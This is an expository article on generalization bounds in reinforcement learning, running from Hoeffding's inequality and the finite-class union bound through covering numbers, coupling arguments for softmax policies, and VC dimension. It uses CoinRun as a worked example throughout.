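# Uniform generalization bounds for infinite policy classes in reinforcement learning

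## The bound for finitely many policies and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. The agent usually trains on a limited sample of situations and later must act in new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far performance on the training sample can differ from performance on new situations, for a given sample size. The bound is uniform if, with high probability, it holds simultaneously for every way of acting that training could have produced. Much of this theory comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples.

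The simplest uniform bound applies when the agent chooses among finitely many policies. Its proof first considers a single policy and then counts the policies, a step that fails for infinite classes.

### Levels, policies and returns

The video game CoinRun is a convenient example. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or has used up 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from a seed, a number that always gives the same level, so an experimenter can train an agent on N levels and then test it on others from the same generator.

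The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. The version in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. In CoinRun, a state is the position of everything in the level, an action is a button press, and H is 1,000.

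A policy π maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The policy class Π is the set of policies that training may choose from, for instance all the policies that one neural network can produce with different weights. The return is the total reward of one episode. Li scales rewards so that the return lies between 0 and 1, and CoinRun fits that scale if the coin is worth 1.

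Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use "environment" for every factor outside the policy's control, such as the obstacles in front of a drone, a gust of wind, or the object a robot arm has to grasp. They put all the randomness in the environment, so a policy and an environment together determine the whole episode. An environment draw, written z, is one independent sample of everything the policy does not control. In CoinRun, z is the seed that determines the level. If a policy randomizes its actions, the draw can include its random numbers too. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, do this for two actions by attaching a random number between 0 and 1 to each step. The policy takes the first action whenever the number is below that action's probability.

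Write R(π, z) for the return of policy π on draw z. Two averages matter:

V(π) = E[R(π, z)]

V̂(π) = (R(π, z₁) + … + R(π, z_N)) / N

The value of the policy, V(π), is its expected return on a new draw. In CoinRun, this is the chance of reaching the coin on a new level. V̂(π) is the average return on the N training levels. The difference between them is the generalization gap, which can be large in practice. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They found substantial overfitting (a much better score on the training levels than on new ones) with fewer than 4,000 levels, and some was still noticeable at 16,000.

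### One policy, then all of them

Take a single policy and fix it before drawing any levels. Its returns on the N levels are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean V(π). How far can their average stray from that mean? Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, which for returns between 0 and 1 becomes

P( |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

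For any s > 0, the average exceeds its mean by at least ε if and only if exp(s · Σ(R(π, zᵢ) − V(π))) is at least exp(sNε). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(−sNε) times the expected value of the first exponential. Because the draws are independent, that expected value is a product of N equal factors. Each return lies between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most exp(s²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The chance is therefore at most exp(−sNε + Ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²). The same bound holds for the chance that the average falls below its mean by at least ε, and adding the two gives the factor of 2 in front.

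Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure. The right-hand side is at most δ when N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, 738 levels are enough. This number doesn't depend on the number of states or the length of an episode.

The step from one policy to many uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For each policy in Π, consider the event that its gap is ε or more. Each such event has probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²), and there are |Π| of them, so

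P( some π in Π has |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2|Π| exp(−2Nε²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for N gives the finite-class bound:

N ≥ ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²).

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) state the same result the other way round in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*. For returns between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π has a gap of at most √(ln(2|Π|/δ)/(2N)). Kakade and Sun note in *Generalization in RL* that the supervised version is often called the "Occam's razor" bound. They also point out that supervised classification is a reinforcement learning problem with a one-step horizon, where the action is the predicted label and the reward is 1 for a correct label.

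The table gives the number of draws needed for δ = 0.05.

| Policies in the class | Draws for ε = 0.05 | Draws for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 18,445 |
| 1 million | 3,501 | 87,522 |
| 1 trillion | 6,264 | 156,600 |

The required number of levels depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so going from a million policies to a trillion adds 2,763 levels at ε = 0.05. Cutting the permitted error to a fifth multiplies the required number by 25 for any class size.

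### Why the trained policy needs the uniform version

The union bound can't be skipped just because training ends with one policy, π̂. The figure of 738 levels for one policy comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applied to a policy fixed before the levels were drawn, whereas training chose π̂ by looking at those levels. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the independence assumption fails because the choice of π̂ depends on all N levels, so its returns on those levels are no longer independent of one another. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, makes the same point for reinforcement learning. A policy computed from the data has a random value function, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it.

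As an artificial example, suppose Π contains a million policies, each of which gets the coin on half of all levels, with successes that are independent from one policy to the next. Every policy then has a value of 0.5. On 738 training levels, a given policy has less than a 1% chance of scoring 0.55 or better, but more than 3,000 of the million will do so, and the best score will be about 0.59. An algorithm that keeps the best scorer will report 0.59 for a policy whose value is 0.5. With 3,501 levels, the best score is about 0.54, which is within the permitted error of 0.05. The union bound loses little here because the policies' successes are independent. Policies that play almost alike would succeed on mostly the same levels, so the union bound would count nearly the same event many times.

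Testing the finished policy on fresh levels also gives a reliable estimate. π̂ is then fixed, and levels drawn after training had no part in choosing it. Wang and colleagues note that the bound for a fixed policy holds for such test samples, so 738 fresh levels suffice again, whatever the size of Π. Cobbe and colleagues averaged over 10,000 episodes for each data point. If each test episode uses a fresh level, that estimates an agent's value to within 0.014 with 95% confidence. When several finished agents are tested on the same set of levels, the finite-class bound applies with the number of agents tested in place of the size of Π. For the nine agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained in this experiment, it requires 1,178 levels at ε = 0.05.

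A uniform bound shows before training how many levels will be enough and, if the trained policy performs badly, whether the class contained a better one. A test is easy to run, but it only evaluates one policy after training. The bound also requires no levels beyond the training set, which matters in robotics, where datasets are generally small, as Majumdar and colleagues observe.

### From small gaps to a near-best policy

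Suppose the uniform bound holds, so that every policy in Π has a gap of at most ε. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average return on the sample and π⋆ the policy in Π with the highest value. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π⋆) − ε ≥ V(π⋆) − 2ε.

The outer inequalities apply the uniform bound, once to π̂ and once to π⋆. The middle one holds because π̂ has the best score on the sample. So π̂ is within 2ε of the best policy in the class. With a million policies and 3,501 levels, π̂ gets the coin at most 10 percentage points less often than the best policy. Reducing that gap to 5 points requires halving ε, which takes 14,004 levels.

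Sutherland's version of the argument uses one-sided bounds, which are enough because it only has to rule out π̂ looking better than it is and π⋆ looking worse than it is. This slightly reduces the number of levels required for the same 10 points, from 3,501 to 3,363.

Real training algorithms search step by step and rarely find the policy with the highest sample average. Kearns and colleagues, who prove the 2ε result for planning with a simulator, point out that uniform convergence still helps when the search ends at a local maximum, because the sample average there is still a reliable estimate of that policy's true performance. By a similar chain of inequalities, if the search stops at a policy whose sample average is within η of the highest in the class, that policy's value is within 2ε + η of the best in the class, regardless of how the search went, how long it ran or why it stopped.

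This guarantee only compares the chosen policy with the best one in Π. If no policy in Π can jump over a moving obstacle, the best of them will fail on many levels, and a policy within 2ε of it will fail on about as many. Agnostic learning is the learning theorists' term for trying to compete with the best policy in a class without assuming that the class contains an optimal one.

### The premises

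The guarantee rests on five premises:

- Π is finite, and the designer fixes it before seeing the sample.
- The N environment draws are independent of one another.
- The same N draws score every policy in Π.
- Returns lie in a known, bounded range.
- The draws that the policy meets in deployment come from the same distribution as the training draws.

Π must be fixed in advance. Otherwise one could train first, define Π as the single policy that training produced, and claim the bound for one policy. A designer can also break this requirement by accident. One who sees poor results, changes the network and trains again on the same levels is in effect searching a larger class, so |Π| has to count every policy in every network that the designer might have tried.

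As Sutherland remarks, every model that runs on a computer occupies a finite number of bits, so every class in practical use is finite. But a policy stored in k bits belongs to a class of up to 2ᵏ members, and at ε = 0.05 each bit adds about 139 levels to the number required. A single 32-bit parameter adds more than 4,400. Sutherland calculates that, in the supervised case, a 100-megabyte image network would need about 28 billion examples even to come within 0.2 of the best possible error rate with probability one half. CoinRun has 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion, so a bound of that size would require more levels than the generator can produce. The theorem is still true for such a class but has no practical content.

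The sample size in the bound counts independent draws. If someone makes 3,500 levels by recolouring each of 350 originals ten times, the sample is much closer to 350 independent draws than to 3,500, so the formula has to use 350.

The bound requires that the same draws be used to score every policy. Supervised learning meets this requirement because a labelled example, such as a photograph, can be used to score any classifier. Chaudhry and Ren, in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, call this reuse of data the key enabler of generalization in supervised learning and add that it is not always possible in reinforcement learning. It is possible in CoinRun, because anyone with the seeds can replay the same levels under any policy. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, make it possible in simulators generally by fixing all the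 random numbers in advance and reusing them for each policy they evaluate.

Without reuse, each policy needs its own sample. Li gives the total sample size for trying every policy separately as proportional to |Π|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, instead of ln|Π|/ε². For a million policies at ε = 0.05, this raises the number of levels from 3,501 to about 3.5 billion. Reuse reduces the number of levels but not the computing time, since scoring a million policies on 3,501 shared levels still takes 3.5 billion plays. A sensible search needs far fewer plays, and the bound also covers the policies it never tries.

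If returns run from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires c² times as many draws for the same absolute error. If a game awards up to one point at each of 1,000 steps, we would need a million times as many levels to estimate the score to within 0.05 of a point. Dividing all returns by 1,000 removes the factor, but an error of 0.05 on the new scale is 50 points on the old one.

Finally, the bound assumes that training and deployment environments come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues split the total error into an intrinsic part, due to the finite sample, and an external part, due to a change in the environment's distribution. More training levels shrink only the intrinsic part. With returns between 0 and 1, the external part can be as large as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they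 assign to any one event. Recent work on generalization often does not make this assumption. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, defines separate training and evaluation distributions over physical properties such as gravity and friction. Majumdar and colleagues recover a guarantee under such a shift, but must assume a limit on how far apart the two distributions are.

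Which part an error belongs to depends on what we treat as a draw. Wang and colleagues class the gap in CoinRun as mostly external, because the agent trains on one set of levels and faces another. Cobbe and colleagues stress that both sets come from the same distribution. If each level is a draw, as it is here, the CoinRun gap is a sampling error, and the finite-class bound is the right kind of bound for it.

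An infinite Π violates only the finiteness premise; the other four can still hold. A class of policies with even one real-valued parameter is infinite, so ln|Π| is infinite and no number of levels satisfies the formula. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each individual policy, but summing over policies no longer works. The usual fix is to count groups of similar policies (a covering number) instead of counting each policy.

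Two other premises can fail when an algorithm collects its own training data. Most reinforcement learning algorithms play some episodes with the current policy, update it, and play more with the new one. The later episodes depend on the earlier ones, so the data are not independent. An episode played by one policy also does not show what another would have earned, because the two policies "may quickly disagree on which actions to take", as Kearns and colleagues put it.

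Neither problem arises merely because the agent generates its own experience. An agent that trains on 500 stored CoinRun levels chooses every move it learns from, but the experimenter drew the levels beforehand and can replay any policy on all of them. The bound then applies to the final policy's average return on those 500 levels, but not to the scores logged during training, which come from earlier policies. Both premises are much harder to justify for a robot in a changing wind or a program that talks to people, where there is no seed to replay.

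## Why infinite classes defeat the union bound, and how covering repairs it

For an infinite class, the union bound adds the same failure probability, 2 exp(−2Nε²), infinitely many times. This probability is positive, so the sum is infinite for every N, and the theorem gives no useful bound on the chance of a large gap.

The union bound gives only an upper limit, so an infinite sum does not show that the gaps are large. The limit is loose when policies tend to fail on the same samples, and Lampert (2018), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, calls it a worst case that is usually too pessimistic. Some infinite classes have large gaps at every sample size, while others need hardly more data than a single policy.

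### A class that memorises and a class that does no harm

Suppose the seed in CoinRun is a random real number between 0 and 1, so that no level ever comes up twice, and the first screen is enough to identify the level. For every finite list of levels, let Π contain one policy that plays perfectly on the listed levels and stands still on all others.

For any N training levels we draw, one policy in Π has exactly those levels on its list, so its sample average is 1. A new level has probability zero of being on the list, so the policy's value is 0. The gap is 1, the largest possible, and a larger sample doesn't help, because Π also contains a policy whose list matches that sample. The uniform bound is therefore false for this class, so no other proof method could establish it.

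The real CoinRun has 2³² seeds, so the class of all such lists is finite, though enormous. A policy that has memorised 10,000 levels gets the coin on about 2 in a million new levels. The finite-class bound doesn't guarantee anything better, because for this class it requires about 595 billion levels at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, more than a hundred times the number of seeds.

Training can still produce a good policy when the uniform bound fails. If Π also contains a policy that plays perfectly everywhere, that policy scores 1 on the sample too, and an algorithm might select it instead of the memoriser. But a uniform bound has to hold for whichever policy training selects, so it fails if Π contains even one memoriser for each sample.

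Some infinite classes need no more levels than a finite one. Suppose A and B are two fixed policies and, for each θ between 0 and 1, the policy π_θ tosses a biased coin at the start of the episode, then plays A with probability θ and B otherwise. If we score each policy on level z by its expected return over the toss, θR(A, z) + (1 − θ)R(B, z), then the gap of π_θ is the same weighted average of the gaps of A and B, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. A bound for A and B, which requires 877 levels at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, therefore holds for every π_θ.

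Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give a supervised example in *Understanding Machine Learning*. The learner has to find a circle, centered at the origin, that separates positive points from negative ones. There are infinitely many possible radii, but if some circle labels every point correctly, ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that is 60 examples.

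### Two partial repairs: limited precision and unequal shares

One repair is to count only the policies a computer can store, as in the earlier estimate for 32-bit parameters. With p parameters of 16 bits each, ln|Π| is at most 16p ln 2, or about 11.1p. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) used a network with 33,500 parameters to play Atari games from screen images. At 16 bits per parameter, the bound for that network requires about 74 million draws for ε = 0.05.

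Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the "discretization trick" and recommend it for rough estimates, but they caution that the answer depends on how the machine represents numbers. Moving from 16 bits to 64 quadruples ln|Π| and, unless the class is very small, nearly quadruples the number of draws, even though the extra digits barely change what most policies do. Wu (2025), in *Generalization via Uniform Concentration*, derives the same count and observes that it guarantees generalization only when the sample is large compared with the number of parameters. At 16 bits, the bound on the gap falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when N exceeds about 5.5p.

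The other repair keeps the class infinite but gives its policies unequal shares of δ. Suppose we can number the policies 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes the class countable. Before seeing the data, allow policy k a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to exactly δ, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the terms cancel in sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy k then satisfies

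|V̂(π_k) − V(π_k)| ≤ √( ln(2k(k + 1)/δ) / (2N) ).

For an error of 0.05, policy 1 needs 877 levels and policy 1,000,000 needs 6,264. A designer can get tighter guarantees for the most plausible policies, or those with the shortest descriptions, by listing them first. But no single error covers the whole class, because the permitted error grows without limit along the list. With 877 levels, it exceeds 1 at about the 10³⁸⁰th policy.

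Although that point is far along the numbering, almost all the memorising policies lie beyond it, however we number them. CoinRun's seeds allow more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different lists of 877 levels, each with its own memorising policy, so the bound is almost certainly vacuous for the policy that matches the training sample.

Unequal shares also cannot handle a real-valued parameter, because no numbered list contains all the real numbers. If every policy in an uncountable class receives a positive share, then for some whole number n, infinitely many policies have shares above 1/n, and the total is infinite again.

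### Representatives

Both repairs still treat policies as unrelated. But if two policies earn almost the same return on every level, their gaps are almost equal, and one application of Hoeffding's inequality can bound both.

Let the distance between two policies be the largest difference between their returns on any single environment draw. An r-cover of Π is a set of policies in Π, called representatives, such that every policy in Π lies within distance r of at least one of them. The covering number 𝒩(r) is the size of the smallest r-cover. Textbooks usually write ε-cover, but here ε already stands for the permitted error.

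Take any policy π and let π′ be its representative. The gap of π splits into three steps:

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ |V̂(π) − V̂(π′)| + |V̂(π′) − V(π′)| + |V(π′) − V(π)|.

The first step goes from π to its representative on the training sample. Their returns differ by at most r on every draw, so their sample averages do too. The second goes from the representative's sample average to its value. There are only 𝒩(r) representatives, so the finite-class bound applies. The third goes back from the representative's value to that of π and again costs at most r. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

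|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2r + √( ln(2𝒩(r)/δ) / (2N) ).

Wu proves the bound this way for general bounded functions. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, adds that we can choose whichever r gives the smallest total. A smaller r shrinks the first term but requires more representatives. We don't have to construct the cover or restrict training to it, because the representatives appear only in the proof.

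The method gives sensible answers for the two infinite classes above. In the coin-tossing class, π_θ and π_θ′ are at most |θ − θ′| apart, so 500 evenly spaced values of θ form a cover with r = 0.001. The bound then requires 2,150 levels at ε = 0.05, which is more than the 877 of the direct argument but still modest. In the memorising class, any two different lists differ on some level, where one policy earns 1 and the other 0. Every pair of policies is therefore at distance 1, so no finite set covers the class for any r below 1.

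Wu points out that the base-2 logarithm of the covering number is the number of bits needed to specify a member of the class to within r. Covering therefore also limits precision, but the precision depends on how much a difference between members affects returns, not on the computer's number format.

### Covering the parameters

To use the bound, we need to know 𝒩(r). The easiest way is usually to cover the parameters and then show that nearby parameters give similar returns.

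Suppose a policy has p parameters, which together form a vector of length at most B. The possible vectors fill a ball of radius B in p dimensions. Sutherland (2024), in *PAC Learning; Infinite H*, shows that at most (3B/α)^p points are enough to cover this ball to within α, for any α up to B. Choose points in the ball one at a time, each more than α away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every vector in the ball is then within α of a chosen point, since otherwise we could have added it. Now put a small ball of radius α/2 around each chosen point. The small balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius B + α/2. Volume in p dimensions grows as the pth power of the radius, so the number of small balls is at most

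((B + α/2) / (α/2))^p = (2B/α + 1)^p ≤ (3B/α)^p.

The logarithm of this number is p ln(3B/α), which grows linearly with the dimension p but only logarithmically with the size of the ball and the fineness of the cover. A similar comparison of volumes shows that any such cover needs at least (B/α)^p points, so placing the points more efficiently would help little.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) studies policies that must withstand errors in the model of the environment. The proof needs a bound that holds at once for a continuum of value functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. A plain union bound fails for an infinite class, so the proof uses a cover. The dimension of this class is the number of states, so covering it multiplies the required sample size by that number.

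### From similar actions to similar returns

For supervised learning, the remaining step is short. Sutherland works it out for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two labels. A small change in the weights slightly changes each prediction, and therefore the loss. Such a function is called L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance x moves its output by at most Lx.

An agent, however, makes up to H decisions in an episode, and each one affects what it faces next. Two policies that differ in a single button press can end up in different parts of a game level. For policies that choose their actions at random, a coupling argument limits this divergence. A coupling runs two random processes side by side and makes their choices match as often as possible.

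Suppose that at every state the action probabilities of π and π′ differ by at most α in total variation distance. Fix an environment draw z, which determines how the environment responds to any sequence of actions. The only randomness left is in the policies' own choices, so let R(π, z) be the return averaged over those choices. Then:

1. Start both policies on z. They are in the same state and stay together as long as they take the same actions.
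2. At each shared state, draw the two actions jointly so that each has the correct distribution and they agree with probability at least 1 − α. This is possible because the two distributions overlap in at least that much probability.
3. The chance that the policies agree at all H steps is at least (1 − α)^H, which is at least 1 − Hα.
4. If they always agree, the two episodes are identical and have the same return. If they don't, the returns still differ by at most 1, because all returns lie between 0 and 1.

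It follows that

|R(π, z) − R(π′, z)| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^H ≤ Hα.

This holds on each environment draw, so averaging over the training draws gives |V̂(π) − V̂(π′)| ≤ Hα, and averaging over all possible draws gives |V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ Hα. These two bounds are the first and third steps of the covering proof, with r = Hα.

The coupling comes from the appendix of *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which uses it to bound how much one update can worsen a policy. There, two policies are α-coupled if they choose the same action for at least a fraction 1 − α of random seeds when both sample with the same seed.

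In general, the factor H is unavoidable. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for pressing the right button at all 100 steps and 0 otherwise. A policy that never makes a mistake gets 1, while one that makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step gets 0.905 on average. The difference is 0.095, close to the bound Hα = 0.1. The difference is smaller in many tasks, but a bound that holds without assumptions about the environment has to cover this one.

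### A worked example with softmax policies

A softmax policy scores each action and chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In a linear softmax policy, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and the action. Suppose there are p = 100 weights, the weight vector has length at most B = 10, and every feature vector has length at most 1.

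If the weights move by a distance x, each score changes by at most x. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) then bounds the change in the action probabilities. Let the scores move in a straight line from old to new, and let δ_a be the total change in the score of action a. Along this line, the probability of action a changes at a rate equal to its current value times the difference between δ_a and the probability-weighted average of all the score changes. The absolute values of these rates sum to at most twice the largest score change, which is at most 2x. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is at most x. The map from weights to action probabilities is therefore 1-Lipschitz in total variation, and an α-cover of the weights gives every policy a representative within α in total variation at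 every state.

Now divide the permitted error ε between the cover and the sampling error. The simplest choice is half each. The cover costs 2Hα, so α = ε/(4H). The representatives must then have gaps of at most ε/2, which gives

N ≥ 2 [ ln(2/δ) + p ln(12BH/ε) ] / ε².

For H = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the radius α is 0.000125. The logarithm of 12BH/ε is 12.39, so the bracket is 3.69 + 1,238.84 and N is about 994,000. For H = 1,000, the logarithm rises to 14.69 and N to about 1.18 million. Making the horizon ten times longer requires less than a fifth more data, because the horizon only changes how fine the cover has to be. The cover for H = 100 may have as many as 10⁵³⁸ members, but N depends on the cover's size only through its logarithm.

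An even split is convenient but wasteful. Making the cover finer is cheap, whereas the sampling error enters as a square. If the cover uses only 3% of ε, the bound falls to about a third of its previous size:

| Horizon H | Draws if the cover uses half of ε | Draws if the cover uses 3% of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626,000 | 226,000 |
| 100 | 994,000 | 324,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,178,000 | 373,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,362,000 | 422,000 |

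These figures rest on the following assumptions, in addition to independent draws, reuse of the same draws for every policy, and an unchanged environment distribution:

- The total return lies between 0 and 1, whatever the horizon.
- The same 100 weights control the policy at every step.
- The bounds on the weights and features hold for every policy and every state.
- The sample average uses each policy's expected return on each draw, averaged over its own random choices.

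The first two assumptions keep the dependence on H logarithmic. If the policy can earn up to 1 point per step, the sample size needed for a fixed error in points grows with H², as it does for a finite class. If the policy has a separate set of 100 weights for each of 100 steps, p becomes 10,000 and the even split requires about 99 million draws. In practice, the last assumption requires playing each level many times to estimate its expected return.

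Covering doesn't always require fewer draws than counting bits. If the 100 weights are stored in 16 bits each, the finite-class bound requires 222,545 draws, fewer than any cover in the table for H = 100. At 32 bits it requires 444,352, more than the 324,000 required by the better cover. That cover in effect records each weight to about 22 bits, a precision determined by the horizon and the permitted error. Its guarantee stays the same if someone moves the policy to a machine that uses more bits per number.

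Most other constants have as little effect as the horizon. *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a general upper bound of p ln(1 + 2BL/r) on the logarithm of the covering number for functions that are L-Lipschitz in p parameters. Multiplying L by 1,000 adds about 6.9 per parameter to this bound, however large L was. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) covers softmax policies with a looser constant, which would raise the figure of 994,000 by about 8%.

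Sutherland notes that the bound from a single cover of a smooth class carries an unnecessary factor of √(ln N). Chaining removes this factor by combining covers at many radii. Wu adds that the worst-case distance is stricter than necessary, since the proof only compares averages.

### The same device in other analyses

Peshkin and Mukherjee's *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* is an early paper that uses covering numbers to bound the error for an entire policy class. It measures the distance between policies by the largest difference in the logarithms of their action probabilities, because its method reweights episodes by ratios of those probabilities. For classes with smoothly varying parameters, the logarithm of the covering number again grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The paper's general sample bound also has a factor exponential in the horizon,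 but that factor comes from the reweighting, not the cover.

More recent proofs also make the cover finer as the horizon grows. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), for instance, covers the policies at a resolution of ε/(2H). Its proof also relies on the structure of the policy class. Without structure, the logarithm of the covering number for action probabilities at a single state grows in proportion to the number of actions. The proof avoids this growth by covering the much simpler functions from which the algorithm computes its policies.

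The number of actions is especially large for a language model, whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word) and whose state is the text so far. The softmax calculation still works because it depends on the number of parameters, not the number of actions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that (6B/ε)^d policies can cover linear softmax models with d parameters to within ε in log-probability. This number does not depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the text. Length does matter when small errors at each token add up over a whole answer. In *An RL View of OPD* (2026), which analyses how one language model can learn from another, length enters the analysis through the resolution of the cover.

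*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded actions. If the agent uses the same linear softmax policy at every step and the expert's policy belongs to the class, the required sample size grows at most as a power of the logarithm of H. This result concerns a different kind of data and a specific training method, so it doesn't imply a uniform bound on returns, but it shows that the required sample size can grow slowly with the horizon in settings beyond the coupling argument.

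### Where nearby parameters do not give nearby returns

Everything so far depends on action probabilities that change gradually with the parameters. In a given state, a deterministic policy instead takes one action until the parameters cross some boundary, then switches to another.

Suppose an agent jumps as soon as the next obstacle is closer than a distance θ. Two agents with thresholds of 2.00 and 2.01 behave differently whenever an obstacle comes to rest between those distances. On such a level, one agent may jump and get the coin while the other waits forever. The total variation distance between their actions at that state is 1, and so is the difference between their returns. Moving the thresholds closer together doesn't help if obstacles can stop at any distance, because some level will still separate the two agents. The class therefore has no finite cover for any r below 1, even though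 it has only one parameter. Kakade notes that classifiers have the same problem.

Replacing the deterministic policy with a steep softmax policy avoids the difficulty only while the weights are bounded. Larger weights make the choice of action closer to deterministic. Raising B from 10 to 10,000 in the example with H = 100 and an even split adds about 553,000 draws, which is manageable. But the bound tends to infinity as B does, so it gives no guarantee for the deterministic policies in the limit. Peshkin and Mukherjee exclude these policies by requiring every policy to give each action at least a fixed positive probability.

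Reusing random numbers causes the same problem for stochastic policies. If each environment draw includes the numbers that select the actions, as in the simulators of Ng and Jordan, every policy acts deterministically on that draw. A tiny change in an action's probability can then change which action the stored number selects, and so change the rest of the episode. The coupling bound still limits the change in the policy's value, but not the change in its return on every draw, so the first step of the covering proof fails.

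Counting bits still works in all these cases because it does not require similar policies to behave alike. For real-valued parameters, the absence of a cover does not determine the size of the gap. In a task with one obstacle and one decision per level, moving the threshold past N training obstacles changes the agent's decisions at most N times. The threshold class therefore has at most N + 1 ways to act on the whole sample, which makes it harmless. Lampert gives another class with one parameter, ω, which chooses between two labels according to the sign of sin(ωx). For any number of suitable inputs, some value of ω produces any desired pattern of labels, so this class can memorise the sample with a single number. Neither the number of parameters nor the worst-case cover distinguishes it from the threshold class.

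*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) instead measures the distance between two deterministic policies by how often they choose different actions on a random input. Thresholds of 2.00 and 2.01 are then close together unless many obstacles stop between them. For every distribution of inputs, the paper bounds the resulting covering number in terms of a VC dimension, which measures how large a set of inputs can be before some patterns become impossible.

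## Counting behaviours instead of policies: VC-type dimensions

A covering number counts groups of policies that behave alike on every possible level. But the training sample contains only N levels, and even an infinite class of policies may behave in only a few different ways on them.

For example, the jumping task has infinitely many threshold policies, but on any m levels they produce at most m + 1 of the 2^m possible patterns of actions. Policies with the same pattern earn the same return on each of these levels, so they have the same sample average.

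### Shattering and the VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, introduced the growth function, the largest number of patterns a class can produce on any m inputs. van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5*, describes it as the number of truly different members that remain when we observe only m inputs. For the class of thresholds, this number is m + 1.

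A policy class with two actions shatters a set of m inputs if it produces all 2^m patterns of actions on them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite. Threshold policies have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single obstacle distance, because one threshold makes the agent jump and another makes it wait. They shatter no pair of distances, because no threshold makes the agent jump at the farther obstacle but wait at the nearer one.

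A linear policy with two actions computes a weighted sum of n observed numbers, adds an offset and takes the first action if the result is positive. Its VC dimension is n + 1, which is also its number of parameters. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech prove this in two steps:

- Some set of n + 1 inputs allows every pattern. Write each input as a row of numbers, with a 1 in front for the offset, and choose inputs whose rows form an invertible matrix. For any desired list of positive and negative scores, we can then solve for the weights that produce it.
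- No set of n + 2 inputs allows every pattern. There are now more rows than columns, so some row is a weighted sum of the others. Consider a policy whose score on each of those other inputs has the same sign as that input's coefficient in the sum. Every term is then positive, so the score on the remaining input must be positive too. The pattern with a negative score there is impossible.

The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but it can be smaller or larger. Feeding the output of one linear classifier into another adds parameters but no new label patterns, while the one-parameter class built from sin(ωx) has infinite VC dimension.

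### How the number of patterns grows

Once m exceeds the VC dimension d, some patterns are missing from every sample. Sauer's lemma shows that most of them soon are. For m ≥ d, the number of patterns is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m inputs and e is about 2.718. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ conceivable patterns, but the class produces at most 2.2 × 10²⁴. Sauer, Shelah and Perles found the lemma independently, according to the University of Delaware's *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved that the growth function either equals 2^m for every m or stays below a fixed power of m, plus 1.

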